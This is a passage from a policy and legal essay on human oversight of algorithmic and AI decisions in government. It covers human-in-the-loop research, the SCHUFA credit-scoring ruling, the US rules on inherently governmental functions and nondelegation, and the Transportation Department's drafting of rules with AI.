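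The delay therefore applies to the oversight rules but not to the bans. A benefits agency that starts using assessment software this autumn cannot legally use it for social scoring, but for more than a year the Act will not require that officials be able to override the software. National law may still require this, as may data protection law, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means.

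## How human-in-the-loop rules work in practice

Lawmakers have required human involvement in individual decisions often enough for researchers to check whether the people involved do what the rules expect. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents on the subject. Of these, 23 were proposed or enacted laws and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned controversial risk-scoring tools used in the United States on criminal defendants and in child welfare.

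Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best-known example. As such rules are worded, almost any human involvement exempts a decision. Fourteen documents stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, though officials in courts and child welfare usually could already. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input. None defines the term, but Green draws three conditions from them: reviewers must have the competence and authority to disagree, must understand how the algorithm works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the output. Article 14 of the AI Act, still a proposal when he wrote, contains similar requirements.

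Green concludes that people mostly cannot provide the oversight that human-in-the-loop rules require, and that these rules make it easier for governments to adopt poor systems.

### Automation bias and bad overrides

Automation bias, the over-reliance that overseers are meant to stay aware of under Article 14, produces two kinds of error. If the benefits agency's software doesn't detect that a payroll record belongs to someone else, and the official doesn't check because there was no warning, the official makes an error of omission. It would be an error of commission if the software marked a claim as not payable and the official signed the refusal, although a payslip in the file showed that the claimant qualified.

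Experts make these errors too. Green cites a study in which London police judged a live facial-recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. Other studies he reviews found that the bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify the output. Explanations of the output do not reliably help either, and sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

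Reviewers also make mistakes when they override a tool. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which raised detention rates. They tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Some overrides are justified because, as Green notes, these tools leave out relevant factors that a judge may have to weigh, but those factors can hardly explain the whole racial gap.

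Together, these findings suggest that reviewers struggle to tell which outputs they should disagree with. Instructing them to disagree more or less often would not fix this.

### Experiments on people working with AI

The largest body of evidence on how these rules work comes from experiments that compare a person alone, an AI system alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, most of them about choosing among fixed options. In over 95% of the human-AI systems tested, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is roughly what an approval rule prescribes.

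Combinations of people and AI outperformed people working alone by a Hedges' g of 0.64, a fairly large gain. Hedges' g divides the gap between two average scores by the spread of individual scores and corrects for small samples. But the combinations did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the two performed better alone. The loss was slightly larger (0.27) when participants had to decide between options. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better than the stronger of the two alone by 0.19, though that gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

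In the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the result of combining people with AI depended heavily on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both by an effect size of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments kept the design constant and changed only the task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment over the machine's.

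A problem for human-in-the-loop rules is that an agency usually buys a system on the grounds that it outperforms the staff who will then supervise it. Green makes the same point with an older observation from research on automation, that operators have to supervise the machine that outperforms them and that this is harder than the task they did before.

The 2024 study mostly covered older systems that classify or predict. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers. They again found that human-AI combinations did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (by 0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers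 checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage. Still, the 2024 study found the same pattern in almost entirely different experiments, using data the researchers had compiled by hand.

In the newer data, combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This finding is exploratory, but it suggests dividing the work between the official and the software rather than having the official approve finished decisions. For example, the software could match payroll records while the official judges whether an unusual family situation counts.

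Whether these figures count against human review depends on the alternative. If the software would otherwise decide alone, adding a reviewer may well lower accuracy. If officials would otherwise decide unaided because the law reserves the function for them, the relevant comparison is with people alone, and AI assistance looks helpful.

But the gain over people alone disappears when the system is wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 participants adapted questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses questions that have an intuitive but wrong answer. In a famous example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants had a chatbot they could consult or ignore. The researchers had secretly instructed it to answer some questions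 correctly and others wrongly.

In the first of Shaw and Nave's three experiments, people with a chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without one when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after errors. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts the machine's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. In a later experiment, they paid participants for correct answers and gave them feedback on each question. This raised performance overall, but wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered it.

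The participants were solving puzzles, with no duty to check anything and no claimant waiting for the outcome. An official who signs refusals may be more careful. But the 15-point drop counts against an assumption behind many approval rules, that a reviewer judges a file the same way with the machine as she would without it.

### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose that the benefits agency makes 10,000 decisions a day and that an official must approve each one. Five minutes is not long to read an application, open the payroll record and compare the two, but it adds up to 50,000 minutes, or about 833 hours, a day. The number of reviewers is the number of decisions multiplied by the time each takes, divided by the length of the working day. With eight-hour days and no breaks:

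| Time per decision | Reviewer-hours a day | Reviewers | Files per reviewer a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 833 | 104 | 96 |
| 1 minute | 167 | 21 | 480 |
| 20 seconds | 56 | 7 | 1,440 |

In 20 seconds, an official can check that the name and amount look plausible but probably can't open the payroll record. An agency with seven reviewers still complies with a rule that requires only that a person approve each decision, and it saves 97 salaries.

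The pressure to cut review hours grows as the software improves. If an agency's software makes 10,000 decisions a day, and reviewers spend five minutes on each file, the agency pays for about 833 hours of reading a day. When one decision in a hundred is wrong, that is more than eight hours per error, even if the reviewers catch every one. When one in a thousand is wrong, it is 83 hours, and a finance department would reasonably ask whether this is worth it. But without review, ten people a day would still receive a wrong decision. Each reviewer would also go about ten working days between errors, which makes it hard to stay alert.

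The agency could have officials read only the doubtful tenth of the files. At five minutes a file, this would take about ten people. But if the software selects those files, reviewers never see the mistakes it made with high confidence.

At one software company, output grew faster than people could review it. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to double, within a year, the number of code changes each engineer completed with the help of AI. Colleagues normally review such a change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 with enough months of activity to compare, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. Some of the increase had other causes, and the paper's main estimate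 is that AI use raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5.

The total volume of changes more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by half, so the load per reviewer doubled. Three things then happened to review:

- The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.
- The share that a person reviewed with a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment held steady at around half of all changes.
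- Automated AI review spread from about 19% of changes to 84%.

The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three changes a month throughout, but silently approved roughly twice as many. Reviewers therefore did about as much proper reviewing as before, and the additional changes were approved with a click or received no human review.

Code quality did not visibly suffer. Developers later undid a slightly smaller share of changes, and they did not make more bug fixes to their AI-written changes in the following two weeks. Much of the old review may have been unnecessary. But the researchers warn that these measures miss many defects, as well as damage that builds up slowly in the code, and that a single company keen on AI, with no limit on its spending on the tools, is not typical. The results are also less reassuring for a benefits agency. Engineers notice and undo faulty code when it breaks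 something, but a claimant who is wrongly refused may not know how to appeal.

Evidence from open-source software, where anyone can propose changes, is patchier. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people together with AI closed without explicit review. In public repositories for AI research and development, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so a few very productive contributors may account for it.

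AI can also review AI's work, as it did at the software company. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes developers who use it to understand changes and draft comments. The survey results there do not suggest that this removes the volume problem, but they are only correlations, and overloaded teams may be the most likely to adopt AI reviewers. Even if it did, an agency that met an approval rule by having a second program read the files would no longer have a person in the loop.

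### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite typically having had little control over what went wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the organisations behind it.

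Green's main example is from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after an incorrect facial-recognition match. The companies that made the system blamed the officers for how they used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and his commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. He and the suppliers had chosen to deploy it in a city with a large Black population, although such systems were known to perform poorly on Black faces.

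The officers were partly to blame, as Green accepts. When 24 out of 25 matches are wrong, a match alone does not justify an arrest, and a careful detective would have looked further. The people who used the system badly were disciplined, but nobody who decided to buy it had to answer for that decision.

An approval rule can create the same position in the benefits agency. The official who has 20 seconds per file signs each refusal in her own name. If a newspaper finds a disabled man whom the agency wrongly refused, the minister can say that the software only advises and that a trained official made the decision. That would be true, but it would conceal who set the staffing level. One reason to keep human review, even if it doesn't improve accuracy, is that it provides someone to answer for the decision, and in this case it fails to do that too.

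An official's signature may give her leverage because she can refuse to sign what she has not read, but only if she can refuse without losing her job or missing her targets.

### A court looks past the lender

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article would protect almost nobody if any human involvement were enough to avoid it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a version of this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts.

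A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had reached her score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whether to lend. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA. OQ went to court, and the German judges referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

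In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application when the score is insufficient. It also reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in legal protection. SCHUFA, the credit agency, could withhold its reasoning on the ground that it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

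The test in the ruling is how closely the outcome follows the automated score, even if a bank employee formally grants or refuses the loan. The ruling's reach is limited, however. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about lenders' behaviour. The CJEU did not examine what any employee did with OQ's file, and according to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in her case. The CJEU also did not specify how much attention a reviewer must give a file for the review to count.

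A benefits agency that runs its own software could argue that the gap does not arise, because the agency makes the decision itself and knows how the software works. A claimant could answer that if officials sign almost every refusal the software proposes, the software is making the decisions. The claimant's argument seems the better reading of the ruling's reasoning, but it extends the ruling.

High agreement is also an imperfect test of whether officials review the software's output carefully. They may agree with it 99% of the time because they don't read the files, or because it is right 99% of the time. Some official guidance treats agreeing too often as a sign that nobody is really reviewing. Green objects to relying on this sign, arguing that if an agency needs its staff to override a system regularly, it should improve the system or stop using it. A better test would be to plant known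 errors among the files and count how many the officials catch.

When Article 22 does apply, it bans the automated decision unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person consents. Even then, the person must be able to ask for human intervention and contest the decision. So part of the remedy for nominal human review is another human review, which happens only if the claimant requests it after she has been refused.

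### Where review works, and what it cannot reach

Defenders of human-in-the-loop rules can accept most of this evidence and reply that it describes bad review. They hold that review works when there are few decisions, the reviewers are competent and nobody is penalized for overriding the machine. The evidence is strongest for competence. The people classifying birds improved on the AI because they knew birds, and Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Limiting the number of decisions also plausibly helps, since at 96 a day one official could spend five minutes on each.

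The third is plausible too, but largely untested. The 2024 meta-analysis did not include penalties for overriding among the factors it compared. Some agencies, including Allegheny County's, have required a written justification and a supervisor's approval for an override. Green lists this among the safeguards that researchers should evaluate. This requirement may prevent careless overrides, but it also gives a busy official a reason to agree if agreeing takes only one click.

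Agencies could also have officials reach a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion. Green reports that this improves how people use the suggestion. But officials then do the whole assessment themselves and use the software as a check, so the agency saves little labour. An approval rule applied this way nearly reserves the function for officials, and it has the drawbacks of doing so.

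These conditions fit a court that hears a few serious cases better than an agency that sends thousands of letters a day. Even in court, a rule can give the reviewer a contradictory task. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score at sentencing and upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so judges have no reason to consult one that may not change any.

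His own proposal moves the human decision earlier. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate and give evidence that any planned human oversight works. It could not use the system until the public had reviewed and approved this justification. This is close to human-in-command because people could refuse the system itself, not just its outputs.

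Even perfect review of individual decisions would not limit how many functions an organisation automates. The benefits agency could automate refusals this year, fraud investigations next year and appeals the year after, with an attentive official approving every decision, without ever breaking an approval rule. At the software company, the share of changes labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%. A strict requirement that a colleague read every change would have slowed this rise, but it would not have made anyone decide how much of the code people should still write. Green's procedure does cover what should be left to people, but only for one system at a time, so the public could approve twenty systems on their merits without ever considering their combined effect.

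## United States law on work only government may do and power it may not hand over

Other rules specify who may perform a function, regardless of the system or supplier. United States federal law has had such a rule for decades, though its drafters had private contractors in mind. Agencies may not hire companies to perform an inherently governmental function, meaning work so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must do it. A separate constitutional rule, the nondelegation doctrine, limits how far Congress may pass its lawmaking power to agencies or private bodies. Neither rule mentions machines, but both bear on some federal officials' recent use of AI to draft regulations.

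### Defining the work that only government may do

The federal government buys much of its work from companies. Circular A-76, an Office of Management and Budget (OMB) policy that dates from 1966, lets an agency make its own staff compete with private bidders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Agencies*, the agency announces the competition publicly and then writes a statement of what the work requires. Agencies must keep work that only government may do out of these competitions, so they need a definition of it.

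In the Federal Activities Inventory Reform (FAIR) Act of 1998, Congress defined an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees have to perform it. The Act adds that such functions require discretion in applying government authority, or value judgments in the government's decisions. They include interpreting and carrying out the law in ways that bind the United States or significantly affect the life, liberty or property of private persons. The definition normally excludes advising officials and gathering information for them.

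The Act itself requires little of agencies beyond a yearly list of their activities that are *not* inherently governmental, which shows firms what work they might take over. FEDweek reports on a letter whose writers asked which agencies had failed to file these lists and complained that many recent ones were "barely decipherable". The ban on contracting out reserved work is in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the purchasing rules for the whole government.

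For years the FAR and Circular A-76 had their own definitions of "inherently governmental function". Congress told OMB to settle on one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* (2014). In response, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy issued *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011), which adopts the FAIR Act's wording and gives agencies two tests for work that no list or statute covers.

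Under the nature-of-the-function test, work is inherently governmental if it involves exercising the sovereign powers of the United States, such as arresting a suspect or sentencing a convicted person to prison. The amount of discretion involved doesn't matter, so sentencing would still be inherently governmental even if Congress fixed every sentence by formula.

The discretion test is easier to get around. Under it, work is inherently governmental if it commits the government to one of several possible courses of action, unless existing rules set a range of acceptable decisions and require meaningful oversight by officials. If the benefits agency described earlier were federal, this test alone would let a contractor apply a table of income limits but not judge whether a claimant's story was believable. The agency could then write guidance on believable stories, have a supervisor check the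 results, and argue that the contractor's judgment was now within limits. Applied to software, the test amounts to a limit on autonomy, which narrow enough instructions would satisfy.

The Office's list of 24 inherently governmental functions includes criminal investigation, combat, hiring federal employees and awarding contracts. It also includes determining "the content and application of regulations", but drafting regulations is on a separate list of work "closely associated" with inherently governmental functions, which contractors may do if officials watch them closely. A contractor may draft a safety rule for an entire industry but not an agency's testimony to Congress. This is probably because a draft rule binds nobody until officials decide to adopt it, usually after public comment, whereas testimony speaks for the agency as soon as someone delivers it.

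The Office also bars a contractor from doing the work if its involvement is so extensive, or its product "so close to a final agency product", that it effectively preempts the officials' decision. A contractor's drafting might therefore start out lawful and become unlawful if budget cuts leave the agency with nobody who could write a different draft.

### Losing control to contractors

In March 2009 President Obama wrote that the line between governmental and commercial work had blurred, and that contractors may have been performing inherently governmental functions as a result. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy was most worried about advice and other professional services, where spending had grown disproportionately. After reviewing reports by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, and by inspectors general, congressional committees and a commission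 on wartime contracting, it concluded that these services carried an increased risk of agencies losing control of their missions and operations.

The FAIR Act's definition makes this easy without breaking any rule. Advice does not count as inherently governmental, so an agency can buy the analysis, the options paper and the draft under separate contracts, each covering only support. The official who signs the result has performed the reserved function, but if she has no analysts of her own, she has little basis for questioning the contractor's recommendation.

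About 30,000 people sent the Office the same form letter asking it to reserve closely associated work as well. It declined and instead created a new category, critical functions, which are those an agency needs in order to carry out its mission and keep control of it. The Office's two examples are analysing burdensome areas of tax law for the taxpayers' advocate at the Internal Revenue Service and mediating disputes at the federal mediation service. Contractors may perform critical functions, provided the agency keeps enough trained employees to understand what it needs, formulate alternatives, manage the work and continue it if the contractor defaults. Agencies must also give their own staff enough work to build skills and retain knowledge of how operations run.

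This requirement addresses the weakness in Wuttke and colleagues' scenario, where the welfare agency had dismissed its assessors. If the requirement applied to software as it does to contractors, the agency would have had to keep enough assessors to take over when the system failed, and reserving the function for humans would have been unnecessary. In practice, keeping such people depends largely on training.

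Enforcement is weak. The Office refused to write a list of critical functions because they differ between agencies and over time, so each agency judges its own capability case by case. The letter states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Under the FAR, a responsible official must confirm in writing, before the agency invites bids, that none of the work is inherently governmental. OMB may review that judgment, but the official who makes it works for the agency that wants the contract. An agency that discovers a contractor doing reserved work should tighten its oversight and take the work back if that fails.

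### The 2025 and 2026 rewrite

In April 2025 President Trump ordered a simplification of the FAR, and the resulting overhaul kept the ban on contracting out inherently governmental functions. Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 7*, applied the new text from November 2025 to the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government. He reported that the relevant subpart remained, mostly with plain-language edits, and listed Policy Letter 11-01 among the requirements still in force. The overhaul deleted the subpart on A-76 competitions because Congress has blocked them since 2008. Koses also told staff with questions about the new rules to try GSAi, the agency's chatbot, before emailing the policy division. This is consistent with the FAR, which has long let outsiders give officials legal advice and interpretations of regulations.

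One of the plain-language edits may have narrowed the list. The law firm Schwabe's *Part 7* (2025), which marks up the old text against the new, shows that the old list reserved "determining the content and application of regulations", while the new one appears to reserve only "deciding the application of regulations". This may be an editor's accident. The list is not exhaustive, and the policy letter still includes content. But the FAR would now do less to stop a department that wanted to leave the substance of a rule to a contractor.

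In June 2026 the FAR Council proposed making the overhaul of this part permanent, in *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, the proposals would remove the A-76 requirements for good. The moratorium on competitions is set by statute, so it does not depend on the FAR. The Defense Department's guidance, in DFARS PGI's *Contractor Versus Government Performance* (2026), still describes the moratorium as a ban on converting civilian employees' work to contract. An amendment published by the House Armed Services Committee for the 2027 defence bill would repeal several of these limits.

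The moratorium protects civil servants from replacement by contractors, but not obviously from replacement by software. An agency barred from hiring a firm to do the work of ten clerks could buy a system that lets two clerks do it, without passing any work to a contractor's staff.

### Whether the rule covers machines

Read literally, the FAIR Act excludes machines too. It requires "performance by Federal Government employees", and the general civil-service statute defines an employee as an individual appointed by an authorised official. Congress wrote that definition for a different part of the code, but no other obvious meaning would include a computer program. On this reading, neither an AI system nor a consulting firm may award a federal contract.

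Employees have always performed their functions with tools. An official who uses a spreadsheet to add up the columns still sets the budget, and an agency can likewise argue that an employee who uses a language model still performs the function. The FAIR Act has no test for when a tool's help amounts to performing the function. The best substitute is the policy letter's warning about work so close to the final product that it preempts the decision, but the Office wrote that warning about contractors.

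The FAR offers even less, because its ban applies to contracts for services and a software licence may count as a product purchase. An agency that built its own model would need no contract for the decisions.

The reasons for the rule apply to software more clearly than its wording does. The Office wanted decisions to rest on the "informed, independent judgments" of officials who answer to the president and whose conduct the law controls. It worried that contractors might have motives other than the public interest and might be outside management's control. A model cannot hold a financial interest, but the company that trained it has its own motives, and no official can discipline the model. If these concerns justify barring a consulting firm from awarding government contracts, they also justify barring the firm's software from doing so.

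### The nondelegation cases

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, but agencies write most binding federal rules because Congress has told them to. Courts allow this if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. According to the syllabus of the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, Congress must make clear "the general policy" the agency is to pursue and "the boundaries" of its authority.

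The Court has rarely struck down a statute under the nondelegation doctrine. In *Schechter Poultry* (1935), it struck down the part of the National Industrial Recovery Act that let the president approve "codes of fair competition" drawn up by trade associations. The government had prosecuted a Brooklyn poultry business under one of these codes. The law firm Venable (2025) describes the doctrine as dormant since 1935.

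In the law at issue in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), Congress let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal, together with the representatives of most miners, set maximum hours for the whole industry. The Court objected that this gave power to private persons whose interests could conflict with those of the competitors they bound. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* treats this private nondelegation doctrine as a second, separate limit on delegation.

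The Court considered both limits in June 2025. In 1996, Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect contributions from telecommunications companies for a fund that supports phone and internet services where they would otherwise be too expensive. The FCC relies on a private company to run the fund. Consumers' Research, a non-profit advocacy group, argued that Congress had given away its power to the FCC, which had then passed it to the company. A federal appeals court agreed that the two transfers together were unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, holding that "no impermissible transfer of authority has occurred", as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC’s Universal Service Fund* (2025).

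The majority upheld the private company's role because the company was "broadly subordinate" to the FCC, which remained "the final authority", according to HWG's *Supreme Court Rules That Universal Service Fund Satisfies Non-Delegation Test* (2025). The FCC did not have to do much to keep that authority. Each quarter the company projects how much the fund will need, and under the FCC's rules the resulting fee takes effect if the Commission does nothing for 14 days. The Commission can intervene but does not have to approve the fee, so in Baum and Laux's terms it holds a switch rather than a gate.

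This precedent is permissive for AI. The intelligible-principle test hardly applies when an agency starts using software, because Congress's instructions to the agency remain as clear or as vague as before. The subordination test is more relevant, but an agency would probably pass it if its head can reject the software's proposals, even if she rarely does. The CJEU's test in SCHUFA is stricter because it depends on how closely the outcome follows the machine's output, and not only on who may overrule it.

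The private branch of the doctrine may also be fragile. Justice Jackson joined the majority but wrote separately that she doubted the private branch was an independent doctrine. Three justices dissented and would have enforced the limits on delegation more strictly, so a later Court could loosen or tighten those limits.

### Coglianese and Lehr's defence

The best-known legal defence of machine learning in government, *Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017), predates this case by eight years. It asks whether agencies could lawfully let algorithms decide individual cases and even make rules. *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017), a short essay based on the article, concludes that government uses of AI "fit well within existing legal frameworks".

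They answer the nondelegation objection by pointing out that people must write a machine-learning algorithm's objective as a mathematical function. The algorithms they discuss then search for the output that scores best on that objective. If a department wants software to choose which lorries to inspect, someone must first decide on an aim, such as the largest expected reduction in crashes per inspection. That instruction is far more exact than the phrases Congress often uses, such as "the public interest", which the Court has accepted as intelligible principles.

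The *Carter Coal* objection also seems weaker against an algorithm. The coal producers could use their power to burden competitors, but an algorithm has no business of its own to protect. Coglianese and Lehr therefore see it as a tool, like the statistical methods agencies already use, and officials remain responsible for the results.

A first objection is that statutes seldom give a single aim. A road-safety law may tell the department to reduce deaths, keep costs reasonable and consider what is technically practicable, without saying how many dollars a life is worth, but the algorithm's objective function needs that number. If the department's leadership chooses it openly, the algorithm may make policy more accountable than before, because anyone can read the trade-off. If an engineer at a supplier chooses it to make the model run well, the engineer has determined the content of a regulation,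 which is inherently governmental work. Coglianese and Lehr's argument therefore succeeds only if officials write the objective.

Bell (2021) objects on other grounds. Algorithms are opaque and find correlations that make no intuitive sense, while American administrative law calls for regulations that rationally link means to ends and that outsiders can review. If a model found that lorries with a certain paint colour crash more often, the correlation might be real, but a department could not defend a rule against that colour without explaining why it matters. Bell expected this tension to restrain agencies' most ambitious uses of AI, at least for now. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, replied in effect that the responsible use of algorithms might serve expertise and democratic accountability better than the status quo. The comparison is fair, since officials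 also have reasons they do not disclose, but it does not help a department that cannot give a court any reason at all.

Language models have changed both sides of this debate. When a chatbot drafts a regulation, no official has translated the statute into an objective function for it. Its developer trained it to produce text that people find useful, and the department instructs it with a prompt in ordinary English, which is about as exact as the statute. That removes much of the first half of Coglianese and Lehr's defence. The second half is weaker too, because the developer may have interests in the matter. Bell's complaint about missing reasons also changes, because a language model supplies fluent reasons for any rule, though they need not be the reasons why anyone chose it.

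### Whether an officer must be human

The Appointments Clause of the Constitution requires the president to appoint the principal officers of the United States with the Senate's consent. Congress may let inferior officers be appointed by the president alone, the courts or heads of departments. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission's in-house judges are officers because they hold continuing positions and exercise significant authority. Under that test, an AI system with a permanent role issuing rules or deciding cases on its own would be doing an officer's work.

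The Supreme Court has never had to decide whether the holder of such an office must be human, and the clause does not explicitly require it. Other parts of the Constitution make it hard to read the clause as allowing a nonhuman officer. Executive officers must swear an oath to support the Constitution, and Congress can impeach civil officers and bar them from holding office again, provisions that make no sense for software. The question became less hypothetical in September 2025, when Albania's prime minister gave an AI system a ministerial title.

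Even if every officer must be human, that requirement restricts only who may issue a rule, not who may draft it. Staff who hold no office write the first drafts of most federal rules. Vaping companies challenged a tobacco rule because the career official who issued it had not been appointed as an officer. In *Moose Jooce v. FDA* (2020), the appeals court in Washington held that the agency's commissioner had cured any defect by later ratifying the rule. A commissioner could presumably also ratify a rule that a machine had written. On this reading, the Appointments Clause reserves the act of issuing rules for people but does little to ensure that they think carefully about the rules they issue.

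### A department that drafts its rules with AI

ProPublica reported in January 2026, from records and interviews with six staff members, that the Department of Transportation (DOT) planned to write regulations with a version of Google's Gemini and had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. At a demonstration for more than 100 employees in December 2025, the presenter reportedly said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a rule. He typed in a topic, and the model produced something like a notice of proposed rulemaking, though one attendee recalled that it lacked the text of the regulation. The department's general counsel said that the aim was "good enough" rules, and wanted them to go from idea to complete draft in 30 days instead of the usual months or years.

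In July 2025, *The Washington Post* reported on a leaked Department of Government Efficiency presentation that proposed using AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations, with software drafting the documents for lawyers to edit. But four senior technology officials told ProPublica that they knew of no plan to extend AI rulemaking to other agencies, and two suspected the department of posturing.

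Under the inherently-governmental rule, a consulting firm offering DOT the same service could draft but not decide. Officials would have to give the firm special attention and check that its draft did not preempt their own judgment. Under the policy letter, agencies must also consider whether time constraints could limit their control, and a 30-day schedule for a rule on gas pipelines looks like such a constraint. One employee understood the presenter to mean that staff would "proofread this machine product". Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, notes that legal and policy experts usually do the work that the department wants to automate. Staff who only proofread would catch a wrong date but would not discover that another approach to the pipeline problem would have been safer.

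The critical-functions test raises more doubts. Since President Trump returned to office, DOT's workforce of 57,000 has shrunk by nearly 4,000, including more than 100 lawyers. If a contractor were doing the drafting, the policy letter would have the department ask whether its remaining staff could still write a complex safety rule unaided. The evidence does not show that they could not, and a department that has lost staff has more reason to want a drafting tool. But the tool also makes it easier not to replace the people who left, and the test concerns what the staff can do themselves.

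DOT is fairly safe from a delegation challenge. Congress gave the power to the secretary and the agencies under him, and an officer will sign the final rule. A challenger could point out that Google's parent company also owns Waymo, whose driverless cars the department regulates, and that *Carter Coal* concerned power given to interested parties. There is no evidence that Gemini's drafts favour Waymo. After *Consumers' Research*, the department could answer that the model is subordinate and the secretary makes the final decision.

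OMB's Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, issued in April 2025, urges agencies to use more AI, though ProPublica notes that it does not explicitly call for AI to write regulations. The memorandum also requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its impact and provide for human oversight. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. A model's draft of a rule plausibly meets that definition if DOT's lawyers only proofread it, but hardly does if they rewrite most of it. These safeguards thus apply only where the human contribution is small, and DOT itself judges how small it is.

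A court would be more likely to examine the reasons for the rule. Federal agencies must show reasoned decision-making, and DOT lost a leading case in 1983, when the Supreme Court ruled that it had not adequately explained its repeal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. If a Gemini draft cites a study that does not exist, or ignores a serious objection from the public, a challenger can have the rule set aside. Bridget Dooling, an administrative-law scholar, told ProPublica that the many words these tools produce do not necessarily add up to "a high-quality government decision". But judges would review the explanation given for the decision, and a well-edited explanation could pass.

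A court would probably not find out whether a secretary had thought about a decision before signing it. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a dispute over stockyard rates, the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", but allowed subordinates to sift and analyse the evidence first. When the dispute returned in 1941, the Court said that judges should not probe how an official had reached his decision. This rule protects officials from endless questioning, but it would also protect a secretary who signed a machine's draft without reading it.

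The public might not know that a machine wrote a draft. The Department of Transportation publishes an inventory of its AI uses, as M-25-21 and earlier laws require, but an entry could show that the department drafts rules with AI without showing which ones. Airlines that want to challenge the aviation rule, once it appears, may have to argue about its reasons without knowing whether a person or a machine supplied them.

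## Decisions that French, German and Italian law keep for officials and judges

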